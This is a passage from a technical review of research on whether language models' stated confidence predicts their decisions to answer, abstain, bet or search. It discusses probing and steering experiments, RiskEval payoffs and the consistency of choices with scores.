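| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
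| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The gap was larger for phrases than for token confidence in all eight pairs. The −0.01 for Gemma 4 means little, because the model wrote 100 for more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers. Kumaran describes the token gaps as near zero or negative in seven of the eight pairs, but at most six fit that description, because the gaps for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA are clearly positive.

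The gap between how well stated confidence predicts decisions and how well it predicts correctness is large here mostly because it predicts correctness badly. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's numerical scores and its token confidence both predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.84, but the numerical scores predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.60, against 0.74 for token confidence. Confidence phrases predicted abstention clearly better than token confidence in only one model-dataset pair, Gemma 4 on SimpleQA (0.80 against 0.62). The results therefore support the claim that stated confidence is a weak estimate of correctness, but they don't show that it is generally more closely linked to the decision than token confidence is.

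The pattern did not depend on the standard decision prompt's warning that some questions had no correct answer. Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gap for phrases stayed positive in all eight pairs.

The gap also appeared in models that reason at length. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3 235B with its reasoning switched on, and added two harder sets of questions, including the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 pairs, with a median of +0.16. Even when the gap was large, the ratings could still be useful for predicting correctness. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS's ratings predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.96 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.77.

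The reasoning models had their own reasoning trace in context both when they rated an answer and when they decided whether to commit to it. A trace full of doubts could lower the rating and encourage abstention, so some of the link between ratings and decisions may come from the shared text. Token confidence is a poor comparison for these models because the answer token often has a probability close to 1 by the end of a trace. In four of the seven pairs with token data, token confidence was worse than stated confidence at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

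### Could a simple threshold produce the gap?

In the five-answer example, the model behaves exactly as if it abstained whenever its score fell below 65. This doesn't require a separate readiness to commit, because the score could be the model's actual estimate of correctness, which it compares with a threshold.

Even perfect calibration would not remove the gap. Suppose a model's scores are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100, and it abstains below a fixed cut-off. The scores then predict abstention with an AUROC of 1.0, but their AUROC for correctness is only 5/6, or about 0.83, because answers with a score of 70, for example, are still wrong 30% of the time. That leaves a gap of +0.17. The average gap for stated confidence across all the models, question sets, prompts and formats in the study was +0.16.

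Kumaran raises this problem and sets out two accounts of where the score comes from:

- **Threshold account:** stated score = evidence of correctness + noise
- **Commitment account:** stated score = evidence of correctness + readiness to commit

In both accounts, the model abstains when the total is too low, and the second term is unrelated to whether the answer is correct. To separate them, Kumaran used token confidence as a stand-in for the evidence of correctness and removed it from the stated score. Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token confidence, then kept the residual, which is the stated score minus the predicted one. If the line predicts 70 and the model states 85, the residual is +15.

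Kumaran argues that under the threshold account the residual is only noise, so it should predict neither correctness nor abstention. Under the commitment account, it should predict abstention but not correctness. The results matched the commitment account. For phrases, the residual predicted abstention better than chance in all eight pairs, with a median AUROC of 0.64, while its median for correctness was 0.49. The reverse residual, token confidence with stated confidence removed, predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

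After the subtraction, Gemma 4's phrases kept about 90% of their power to predict abstention on SimpleQA, while GPT-4o's kept 17%.

This test is less decisive than it looks, because noise can also predict abstention. Suppose the evidence justifies a confidence of 70 in each of two answers, but the model overrates one by 10 points and underrates the other by 15. With a threshold of 65, it commits to the answer it scores at 80 and abstains on the one it scores at 55. The residuals of +10 and −15 predict both decisions but not which answer is correct, which is the pattern Kumaran found.

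For this to happen in the experiment, the same error would have to affect both the rating and the decision, which were made in separate calls. That is plausible because both calls contained the same question and answer, and the models without reasoning ran with greedy decoding, so a quirk in how a model judges a particular answer could easily appear in both. The residual analysis is good evidence that stated confidence is not just token confidence plus an error that arises when the model writes the score, but it doesn't distinguish a readiness to commit from a persistent mistake about whether the answer is right.

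Kumaran puts some weight on the fact that, in several pairs, the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5. Lower residuals went with more correct answers and also with more abstention, which should not happen if the residual carries extra evidence about the truth. But tied scores can produce the same reversal. Suppose a model scores nearly every answer at 100, and the few lower scores tilt the fitted line slightly upwards. The predicted score then rises with token confidence while the actual score stays at 100, so among those answers the residual is largest where token confidence is lowest. This probably explains Gemma 4's results on MMLU-Pro, where the AUROC for correctness was 0.22 for the residual and 0.80 for token confidence. A scale of ten phrases also produces many ties, so they probably contribute to the other reversals. Ties would tend to hide a link between the residual and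 abstention, though, so this objection does not undermine the main finding.

### A signal in Gemma 4 before the decision

Kumaran also looked for the commitment in Gemma 4's activations, recorded at the token immediately after the model's answer, in a prompt that did not mention abstaining. A linear classifier trained on these activations predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a second, trained to predict correctness, reached only 0.66. Stated and token confidence together predicted the decision at about 0.82, so the activations held information that the measured scores did not fully capture.

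The classifier for the decision reached only 0.68 at the end of the question. Kumaran concludes that the signal emerges largely after the model has committed to an answer. But the model also reads the list of options after that point, so the comparison can't show whether the signal came from reading the options or from giving an answer.

The answers formed two clusters along the direction the classifier used, the smaller with 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma 4 later abstained. Kumaran interprets this as a nearly all-or-nothing signal that exists before the model is asked for a decision. The clusters are less surprising than they sound, because the classifier was designed to find a direction that separates the two groups.

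A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so Kumaran turned to steering. He took one direction from the difference between answers with high and low stated confidence, and another from the difference between answers with high and low token confidence. The two overlapped moderately, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). Kumaran removed the part of the stated-confidence direction that overlapped with the token-confidence direction, then added the remainder to Gemma 4's activations just before it decided whether to commit.

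On 200 held-out questions, pushing towards low confidence increased abstention more than pushing towards high confidence reduced it, perhaps because Gemma 4 already rarely abstained. The part of the token-confidence direction that was not shared also changed how often the model abstained. In Gemma 3 the two directions were too similar to separate, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80, so the finding that something specific to stated confidence can shift the decision comes only from Gemma 4.

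Kumaran claims that one internal state influences both the written score and the later decision, as in the shared-state arrangement, not that the score causes the decision. The model made the decision without seeing the score. It was deciding whether to stand by an answer it had already given, and the study did not test how the model chose that answer over the other options.

### Where the model computes the score

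An earlier study by Kumaran and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B arrives at the confidence it states. The prompt contained, in order, a trivia question, Gemma's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. At the line break, the model has read the answer but not the instructions, so any confidence signal there must have formed without a request for a rating.

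Steering at the line break moved the stated rating up or down, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final colon also moved the rating, but in later layers, around 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. This suggests that Gemma evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when it writes a rating.

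The researchers then copied the activations at the line break from a question where Gemma had stated low confidence into one where it had stated high confidence. Gemma's rating fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence question did not lower the rating this way, so the activations at the line break carry information about confidence, not just the content of the answer.

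They also blocked the final colon from drawing on certain earlier tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the line break changed up to 21% of ratings, while blocking the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. With the longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, which they attribute to the information travelling through the hundred or more tokens in between. The storage account therefore doesn't depend on a single route through the network.

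These results count against the view that stated confidence is a simple readout of token probability. If it were, the rating should depend on the position just before the answer, where the model produces the probabilities for the answer's first token, but interventions there left the rating unchanged. A linear predictor explained about 20% of the variance in ratings from that position and about 75% from the line break. Token probabilities accounted for 10% of the variance, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

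The experiments make it unlikely that Gemma copies its stated confidence from the answer's probability, but token probability did predict the ratings a little. The two can overlap because a model judging how well an answer fits a question would use much of the same knowledge that made the answer probable.

Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored signal as an evaluation of the answer's quality, not as a commitment. The signal's location fits either description. A model could judge an answer right after giving it, then use that judgment both to rate the answer and to decide whether to stand by it. The timing supports the commitment view in one respect, because the model has already chosen its answer when the signal forms.

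The main results also held with a numerical scale, on two other sets of questions and in the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, information about the eventual rating built up over the reasoning trace and peaked at its last token. Averaging out the activations at the line break no longer disrupted the rating, possibly because the trace contained several copies of the same information.

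### Replacing the model's answer

If a score reports a commitment, it should depend on which answer the model committed to and not on which answer is true. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, tested this by changing the answer in the conversation before the model rated it. In one example, the question asks for Henry Feilden's occupation and the model answers "architect". The correct answer is "politician". The researchers replaced "architect" with each of four alternatives, then measured how far the model's confidence fell:

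| Replacement | Example | Change in confidence measure |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| The correct answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated answer of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

The measure is the model's preference for beginning its confidence score with the tokens of high numbers such as 85 over those of low numbers such as 15, calculated from raw token scores before they become probabilities. For Qwen2.5-3B, the model in the table, changes in this measure correlated with changes in the written confidence score at about 0.82.

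Confidence fell by a similar amount whether the replacement was true, false or absurd. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the parts of the network that inflate the score respond to the answer the model committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

The experiment covers one small model and one set of questions. The researchers kept only confident wrong answers for which inserting the truth sharply lowered confidence, so the first row of the table was bound to be negative. The other three replacements also lowered confidence, which is more informative. Even so, a model that sincerely but wrongly believed Feilden was an architect would also rate "politician", "priest" and "board game" lower. The result shows that the score follows the model's view instead of the facts, as it would with any mistaken belief.

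In other cases, inserting the correct answer raised confidence. Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of the network responsible for that increase, and none of the top ten were among the top ten for the overconfident cases. Confidence can apparently reflect the correctness of some answers the model failed to give, so the mechanism that is insensitive to truth is not the only one that affects the score.

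Confidence fell even though the replacement answers appeared in the model's own turn, where models usually give higher scores than they give to a user's answers. In these selected cases, then, something about the original answer still affected the score after that answer had been replaced, and the score did not depend only on which answer the text attributed to the model.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

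Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters represent stated confidence and correctness differently. They sampled 50 answers to each question to measure how often a model got it right, then trained one linear predictor to predict that accuracy from the model's activations and another to predict its stated confidence. If stated confidence mainly estimated correctness, a model might be expected to represent the two in similar ways.

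Both worked on new questions in Qwen2.5-7B, explaining 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence. But the directions they used were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Kumaran found something similar in Gemma 4, where the directions for correctness and for the later decision had a cosine similarity of −0.01.

A right angle between two directions is less remarkable in these models than in ordinary space, because activations have thousands of dimensions and two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The result also depends on how researchers define the directions. When Miao and Ungar instead subtracted the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy, the similarity rose to +0.26 in one layer. The two signals are therefore mostly, but not completely,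 separate in these models.

Miao and Ungar explain the mismatch as a readout failure, in which the model has good information about its accuracy but the process that writes the score fails to use it. They read the accuracy estimate from the model's activations and steered the stated score to match. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral-7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B.

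If the commitment view is right, the same mismatch arises because the score accurately reports the model's commitment to an answer rather than the answer's chance of being correct. Miao and Ungar's experiments can't settle this, because they never asked the models to commit to an answer or abstain. Their steering shows that the activations contain useful information about accuracy, but it doesn't show what the unsteered score reports.

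### Scores written before any answer

The evidence from Gemma and from the answer replacements comes from scores that models gave after an answer was already in the text. When a model instead writes scores such as "A 70, B 20, C 5, D 5" before its answer, the commitment view's prediction depends on when the commitment forms.

If the model already leans firmly towards one option when it starts writing, its highest score should match the coming answer, and editing the scores should not change that answer. Classifiers that predict a model's decision before it has written any reasoning give this view some support. However, the best evidence for a commit signal places it just after the answer. If the signal usually forms there, scores written earlier would be estimates of something else, and they should be worse than later scores at predicting whether the model will stand by its answer.

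Miao and Ungar collected confidence scores from before the answer. One of their prompts asked models to rate their chance of solving a problem without solving it, and another asked for the rating first and the solution afterwards. With the second prompt, the directions for accuracy and confidence became opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. They call this reasoning contamination, and suggest that work on the problem interferes with the rating. But they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The change may have come from the instruction to solve the problem, or from the position where they took the activations, since the first prompt ended just where the score should go and the second ended with instructions for formatting the answer.

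These early scores were poor estimates of accuracy, which is compatible with the commitment view but also with other explanations. Each was a single rating of the model's chance of success, so it can't show whether the model already favoured a particular answer. A more direct test would ask the model to score every option, then to answer, and then, in a separate call that doesn't show the scores, to commit or abstain. If the chosen option's early score predicted that decision as accurately as a score collected after the answer did, the model's readiness to commit probably formed before it wrote its choice.

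## The view that stated confidence and action come apart

In several experiments, models' stated confidence often disagrees with their behaviour. Models bet against their own forecasts and answer questions that are bad risks by their own scores. The two should usually agree if models chose by their scores, or if the scores reported a commitment. The view in this section is that writing a confidence score is a separate skill from acting under uncertainty, so a model can write good scores and then act without using them.

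The two main studies behind this view compare a single confidence value with a decision about whether to bet, search, back down or abstain, and neither collected scores for the individual options.

### Bets against the model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first checked whether the models could bet sensibly when the true odds were obvious. The prompt gave the model $100 and a market on a fair coin toss, with heads priced at 25%. Because that price is below the true 50% chance, a model maximizing its average return should bet all $100 on heads. A model with logarithmic utility, for which each extra dollar is worth less than the last, should bet (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or a third, of its money. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the optimal bet every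 time, and every model except Gemma 2 9B always picked the right side.

The main experiment used 366 questions from Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities for future events. All of them opened after the models' training data ended. Pal and colleagues collected two measures of confidence. Stated confidence was what the model wrote after analysing the question, and token confidence was the probability of the token "T" when the model had to reply T or F. In a separate prompt, the model saw the question with a market price and had to place a bet. A model that gives an event a 30% chance should bet on "no" if the market price is 45%.

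No model took the side implied by its confidence in more than 79% of its bets, whichever kind of confidence or utility function the researchers used. Across these settings, the GPT models often took the wrong side in more than half of their bets. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the optimum than betting nothing would have been. The bets weren't random, though, because the side a model took under one utility function correlated at about 0.9 with the side it took under the other.

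A market price is also evidence, so a model that gave a 70% estimate could reasonably lower it on seeing a price of 45%. But any estimate between the two is still above the price, so the model should still bet "yes", but less. Deferring to the market can therefore explain small bets on "yes", but not bets on "no".

The betting prompt included an instruction to form a probability before betting, so the bets that contradicted the model's first estimate may have followed a second estimate that nobody recorded. When the first estimate is close to the market price, a small difference between the two estimates is enough to change the side of the bet. The prompt's worked example may also have had an effect. In it, a bettor whose estimate was ten points above the market bet on "yes", and there was no matching example for "no". The coin-toss prompt had examples of both, so the coin-toss check would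 not have caught a model that copied the direction of the betting example.

### Searching when unsure and backing down when challenged

In the tool-use experiment, Pal and colleagues measured each model's stated and token confidence in its answers to 400 trivia questions. In a separate conversation, they asked the same questions but offered a search tool, which the prompt described as reliably correct and to be used only when the model was unsure. They didn't assume a cut-off for "unsure". They sorted the questions into ten equal groups by confidence and computed the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model answered without searching. A score of +1 means that the model searched less often with each step up in confidence, and 0 means no relationship.

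Most scores were positive but well below +1. Mistral Small's searches were almost unrelated to its stated confidence, as were Llama's searches to its token confidence. The measure ignores the size of the effect. A model whose search rate falls steadily from 12% in the least confident group to 3% in the most confident gets a perfect score, even though it rarely searches when it is unsure. A model that states nearly the same confidence for every question can get a low score because the order of its groups is mostly noise.

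In the third experiment, the model answered a question, the user replied that the answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether the model kept its answer. They compared this with token confidence rather than stated confidence and, for the three open models, also with how often 100 sampled answers agreed with the original. On the same −1 to +1 scale, token confidence was a good predictor of whether GPT-4o mini (0.88) and GPT-4o (0.84) kept their answers. It was a weaker predictor for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.44) and hardly predicted what Llama did (0.04). Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was −0.17.

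In a variation on this experiment, the researchers told the open models to end their first response with a percentage confidence. When the user then challenged the answer, the models' behaviour was more consistent with the sampled measure of confidence, by 0.19 on average, but barely more consistent with token confidence (0.01). Writing a score seems to have changed what some models did next. But it is hard to attribute the improvement to the score itself, because telling the models to answer briefly without step-by-step reasoning produced half the improvement, and much of the gain came from two models on GPQA, where their original consistency had been close to zero.

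### A weak link with calibration

Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. Across Pal and colleagues' experiments, the rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, ranging from −0.46 to 0.69. The correlation between consistency and task performance was higher, at 0.51. These figures are very rough. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the calibration figures did, so the data are compatible with both no link and a fairly strong one.

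The researchers also found that stated confidence was much better calibrated than token confidence (an average calibration error of 0.13 against 0.43) but less consistent with behaviour (0.36 against 0.47). Measuring confidence by sampling did best on both. But they used stated confidence only for betting and searching, and sampling only for challenges, so the comparison can't separate the quality of the measure from the difficulty of the experiment.

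### Answering when the penalty is too high

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, studied the decision to answer or abstain with a test called RiskEval. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the model's confidence is *c*, answering earns on average

*c* − (1 − *c*)λ

This is at least zero when *c*(1 + λ) ≥ λ, so the model should answer only if

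*c* ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

At 80% confidence, a model that answers scores 0.8 − 0.2λ points on average, where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. This average is zero at a penalty of 4. At a penalty of 10 it is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 points, so the model should abstain. The confidence needed to justify answering is about 91% at a penalty of 10 and 99% at a penalty of 100.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models with penalties of up to 100. The prompt stated the payoffs but not the threshold, and each model gave its answer and a numerical confidence in the same reply. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which a model's decision matched the one the rule gives for its stated confidence.

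The models answered almost everything at every penalty. They looked consistent when the penalty was low, because the rule also required answering. At penalties of 10 or more, consistency fell sharply on the harder benchmarks. The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three, averaged over these penalties. Regret is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold when the decision broke the rule, and zero otherwise. The last two columns give points per question divided by 1 + λ, which puts different penalties on one scale.

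| Model | Mean stated confidence | Policy consistency | Regret | Score, model's own decisions | Score, rule applied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 61.9% | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 40.3% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 19.2% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 14.8% | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.761 | 11.9% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |

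Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest policy consistency of the ten models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning had the lowest. This measure can be misleading because it counts small violations the same as large ones. GPT-4.1-mini broke the rule on 85% of questions, but its regret was small, so its confidence was usually just under the threshold. GPT-5-nano is a clearer case of a model acting against its stated confidence. It stated about 51% on average and answered anyway, which at a penalty of 10 means an expected loss of more than 4 points per question. High consistency can also be misleading, since a model that states 100% confidence on every question and always answers never breaks the rule.

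Stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, so the models were not inflating their scores to justify answering. In another version of the prompt, the researchers told models to abstain if their confidence was too low, but abstention, regret and consistency stayed almost the same. The models still had to give their "best answer" before their confidence, so the score may have come too late to affect the decision. Models that reason first could have weighed the risk before answering, but DeepSeek-V3.2 followed the rule less often with reasoning than without it (11.9% against 18.1%).

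### Applying the rule from outside

A separate program can make the decision instead, discarding the answer if the stated confidence is below λ / (1 + λ). On Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, this improved the score of every model that Wang and colleagues tested, by 0.31 to 0.69.

They conclude that the models' confidence contains useful information that the models fail to use. The gains on this benchmark are poor evidence for that, because none of the ten models reached zero even with the rule, and a program that abstained on every question would have scored zero. The results on GPQA's hardest subset are better evidence. Averaged over all penalties, the outside rule raised GPT-5-nano's score from 0.156 to 0.264 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.366 to 0.386, which total abstention could not do. However, a program that ignored the confidence scores and stopped answering above a certain penalty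 could still achieve some of that gain.

The outside rule works well only if the model's confidence scores are accurate. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged about 81% even though it got nearly everything right, and the rule slightly lowered its score. Overconfidence does more damage because the program then accepts wrong answers.

Moon found the same problem using the token probability that a model's own answer is true. At a threshold of 75%, abstaining on every question scores 0.75 points per question, but an outside threshold on the raw probabilities scored only 0.65. After recalibration with labelled answers from the same question sets, the outside threshold scored slightly higher than total abstention. It fell below total abstention again when the recalibration came from one question set and was applied to another about more obscure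 facts.

Changing a threshold applied outside the model at least has predictable effects. Moon also trained a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, to decide for itself whether to answer, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, which was not used in training, it answered 1% of the questions. Adding a line asking for a reply of a few words raised this to more than 90%.

With labelled data, the program can choose a cut-off to meet a target error rate instead of deriving it from a penalty. *ThinkJev* (2026) did this for models' fast, System 1 answers. It reports that, with a target of 5%, Qwen3.5-27B answered 24.5% of the test decisions, with an error rate of 3.9%. With a target of 1%, the model answered none.

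An outside program also isn't always better than a well-prompted model at deciding when to abstain. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that asked for a confidence score, announced payoffs and added principles about honesty and evidence. They compared the model's own decisions with a cut-off on stated confidence that let through the same number of answers. The cut-off did better for GPT-5 mini, where 32.3% of the answers given were wrong, against 35.5% when the model decided. The model's own decisions were slightly better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and clearly better for Llama 3 8B (51.5% wrong, against 57.1% with the cut-off). In those two models, the decision to abstain seems to have drawn on information that the stated score missed.

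### Is the score what the model believes?

A mismatch between a model's confidence score and its action shows that the model ignored its belief only if the score measured that belief. Pal and colleagues measured confidence in one conversation and bets or searches in another, so the model's belief may have differed the second time. The use of separate conversations can't be the whole explanation, because Smolin and Wilder also used them and found that capable models' decisions were highly predictable from their stated probabilities, and RiskEval found a mismatch within a single reply.

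A habit of answering would explain much of RiskEval's results. Chat models are trained mostly on questions that are meant to be answered, and "provide your best answer" is a request for one. The habit also appears when the right option is missing. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave models legal questions that required them to pick the relevant court holding, and removed the correct holding from 1,670 of the questions. GPT-6 Luna Decisions still picked a holding for 60.8% of those questions. But a habit of answering can't explain the bets, because the models had to bet and could choose only which side to take.

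The scores themselves may be flawed. Stated confidence depends on things that should not affect a belief, such as whether the answer appears in the model's own turn or the user's. Pal and colleagues find it plausible that none of their measures is the belief a model acts on, and equally plausible that models have no fixed confidence to measure. Actions may sometimes be the better guide. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models staked a fictional currency on their predictions. Predictions with stakes of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, while those with tiny stakes were much less reliable. A model whose bets disagree with its stated confidence could therefore be acting on good information that it reports badly, which would still be a serious problem for anyone who relies on the report.

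### Why some models do follow thresholds

The strongest conflicting result comes from Barkan and colleagues, who found that models accepted or declined coding contracts in line with their stated chance of success. The studies conflict partly because they define consistency differently. Barkan and colleagues fitted the confidence cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones at each level of the model's running profit, and nearly all decisions fell on the right side of it. RiskEval sets the cut-off according to the penalty for an error. A model that always answers above 40% confidence, whatever the penalty, would look perfectly consistent in Barkan and colleagues' analysis and badly inconsistent in RiskEval. A model that accepts almost every contract can also easily match a fitted cut-off.

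The prompts differed as well. Barkan and colleagues required the model to state its likelihood of success and then decide immediately, before attempting the task. They also told it to decline any contract it wasn't confident about. Because the score came first, it could influence the decision, and the model had no finished answer to withhold.

Another difference is whether the model has to work out the threshold. GPT-4o and the other models in the four-phase study abstained more when the prompt stated a higher threshold, whereas RiskEval gave only the penalty. Arithmetic alone is probably not the obstacle. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered models gambles with known odds, and GPT-5-nano took 99.9% of those that were better on average than the sure alternative and 0.2% of those that were worse. The same model did very badly on RiskEval, where it had to supply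 the probability itself.

Models may fail at combining the steps. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) also set rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions, and by Moon's account its models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value. Moon's own results fit this explanation. Two mid-sized models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability that an answer was correct. When they were deciding whether to abstain on their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate by less than four percentage points.

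Stating the threshold does not help every model. Moon's small models were only 6 percentage points more likely to keep an answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Moon reports that four frontier models in a study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than if they had abstained on every question. More capable models seem to adjust in the right direction, but not by enough.

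The scoring described in a prompt also affects whether a model answers, but not in the way an expected-value calculation would predict. Zong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 1 point for a correct answer and 0.4 for abstaining, and deducted 1 point for an error, so answering was worthwhile only above 70% confidence. The model withheld 48% of the answers it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 moves that threshold above 99%, but the model withheld 47%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 increased this to 78%. Abstaining was then always the better choice, since even a correct answer earned only 1 point, but the model still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. RiskEval gave no points for abstaining, so it did not test the incentive that affected GPT-5 mini most.

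### Models released in 2026

The closest tests on newer models use a different design from the original experiments. In Zong and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite responded only weakly to announced payoffs, much like the older models in RiskEval. Principles about honesty and evidence improved its abstentions more than the payoffs did.

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had the same model play a chess variant in which each side secretly chooses which piece the opponent must capture to win. In every reply, the model gave a move and listed squares where the opponent's hidden piece might be, with a probability for each. Among 91 captures for which it had listed at least two squares, 73.6% were on a square it had not listed. Because the belief and the move came in one reply, a change of mind between conversations can't explain this. But players also capture pieces for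 reasons other than finding the hidden piece. In one game, the model put 70% and 20% on two squares, captured a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because the hidden piece happened to be there. Editing agents' text and activations, as *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does, is a better way to test whether a belief affects a move.

Newer models do take account of stakes in some settings. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 became more cautious as the money at stake grew. They gave up about 5% of a gamble's average value to avoid risk at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. Llama 4 Maverick also kept answering in RiskEval regardless of the penalty, which may be partly because it responds little to stakes in general,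 and not only because it fails to use its confidence.

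## Whether models choose the option they score highest

In bets, searches and refusals, a model mostly decides whether to act on a single confidence value. A more direct test is to have it score every option and see whether it picks the highest-scored one. No published study appears to report how often this happens with stated scores on questions that have a right answer, though at least two collected the data needed to calculate it.

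### Limits on the unreported match rates

Omar (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave 12 models 655 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, each in three wordings. Every reply contained one answer and four percentages, one for each option, adding up to 100. The article reports accuracy and average confidence. GPT-4o, for example, got 74% of the questions right, and its confidence averaged 64% when it was right and 59% when it was wrong. The article does not report how often the models chose the option they scored highest.

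The averages limit how common overrides could have been. If the scores add up to 100, any option above 50 must be the highest, so a model overrides its scores only if it chooses an option below 50. Google's Gemini had an average confidence of 86.5%. At most 27% of its answers could have scored 50 or less, even if all the others scored 100, so Gemini chose its top-scored option at least 73% of the time. For GPT-4o, whose confidence averaged 63%, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 26%. Both minimums assume that the article's "confidence" is the score of the chosen option and that the scores did add up to 100. The real rates are probably much higher, but the article doesn't include enough information to confirm that.

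Duan and colleagues collected a choice and a probability for every option in one reply, but they don't report a match rate either. They do report the Brier score, which for each question adds up the squared differences between each option's stated probability and its true value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). If a model scores a wrong option at least as high as the right one, the total for that question is at least 0.5.

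GPT-6 Luna correctly answered all 200 questions sampled from ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions. Its average Brier score was 0.001, so its total across the 200 questions was at most 0.3, allowing for rounding. Scoring a wrong option highest on even one question would have pushed the total above 0.3, so the model must have scored the right answer highest every time. It also chose the right answer every time, so the match rate was 100%.

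The model's choices and scores are most likely to agree here, because it was nearly certain of every answer. On harder questions, the errors are too large for the calculation to rule out frequent overrides. The reply template also put the choice before the probabilities, so the model may have scored the options to match the choice it had already made.

### Scores and choices from separate questions

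A model can also score options and choose between them in answer to separate questions. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested this with Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of writing text. It asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each option, then checked whether the option with the highest probability of "yes" was also the one Jev chose when asked to pick from the same list.

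Jev's direct choice was right 85.4% of the time, while the option with the highest "yes" probability was right at most 78.5% of the time, even when every tie for first place counted as correct. The two methods must therefore have picked different options in at least 6.9% of cases. Padding the list to as many as 128 options barely changed the separate probabilities, but they were still a worse guide to the right answer than asking Jev to choose. Jev's probabilities are not stated confidence, so the mismatch rate could be quite different for a language model that writes its scores.

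The closest measurement of whether language models choose by the numbers they give in their replies comes from gambles. In *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models chose between a gamble with a good chance of a small prize and one with a poor chance of a larger prize, and also put a price on each. Their choices were inconsistent with their prices in 48.4% of cases at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The rate of inconsistency was low when one gamble was better in every respect, so the models were not simply failing to compare the gambles.

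The experiment shows that a model can rank two options one way when it puts a number on each and the other way when it chooses, although the numbers were prices rather than confidence scores, and neither gamble in such a pair is the correct answer. Psychologists have long known of the same reversal in people. One explanation is that being asked for a number draws attention to different features of an option than being asked to choose. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) suggests that this may explain why language models' survey answers depend on the response format, but its experiments don't identify the mechanism.

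### Scoring options one at a time

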